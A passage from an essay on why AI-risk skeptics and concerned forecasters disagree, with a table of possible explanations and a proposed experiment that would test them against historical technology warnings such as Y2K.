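| Biased search | People prefer friendly evidence, especially when nobody will check their forecasts soon | Strong believers in AI risk were extreme only at long range, but the 2023 groups also differed widely on 2030 questions |
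| Trust in one's own experts | The same argument counts for more when a trusted person makes it | Most skeptics would ignore a change of mind by alignment researchers |
| Different standards of evidence | The same people discount theory on subjects other than AI | Nobody has tested these groups on another subject |

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest running a similar project on another subject and checking whether people who trust theoretical arguments make better or worse forecasts. An experiment could do both using, say, 40 old warnings about new technologies, each obscure enough that few readers know how it turned out. Researchers would prepare a file on each warning, some containing only a theoretical argument and others only early observations. Skeptics and concerned participants would forecast the outcome before and after reading each file, and the researchers would use the change in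 their odds to measure how much weight they gave it.

If the two groups gave the files similar weight, their disagreement over AI would have to come from their starting points or from something specific to AI. If the skeptics gave less weight to theory in every field, the cause would be their standards of evidence, and the outcomes would show whether they were right. The researchers could also measure trust by randomly varying whether a file's author appeared to be a superforecaster or a specialist. They could test for biased search by letting participants choose which extra documents to read, after telling half of them that they would see their scores the next day and the other half that they would wait a year. If confirmation bias is stronger when feedback is delayed, the second half should choose more documents that agree with their first guess.

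Choosing the cases would be difficult. Researchers who know how a story ended may pick documents that make the ending look obvious, so they would have to use everything written before a fixed date. Famous alarms would be useless because most people remember them. The hardest cases would be warnings that prevented the disaster they predicted. An experiment that scored Y2K as a false alarm, for example, would reward people for ignoring a warning that led programmers to fix the fault.
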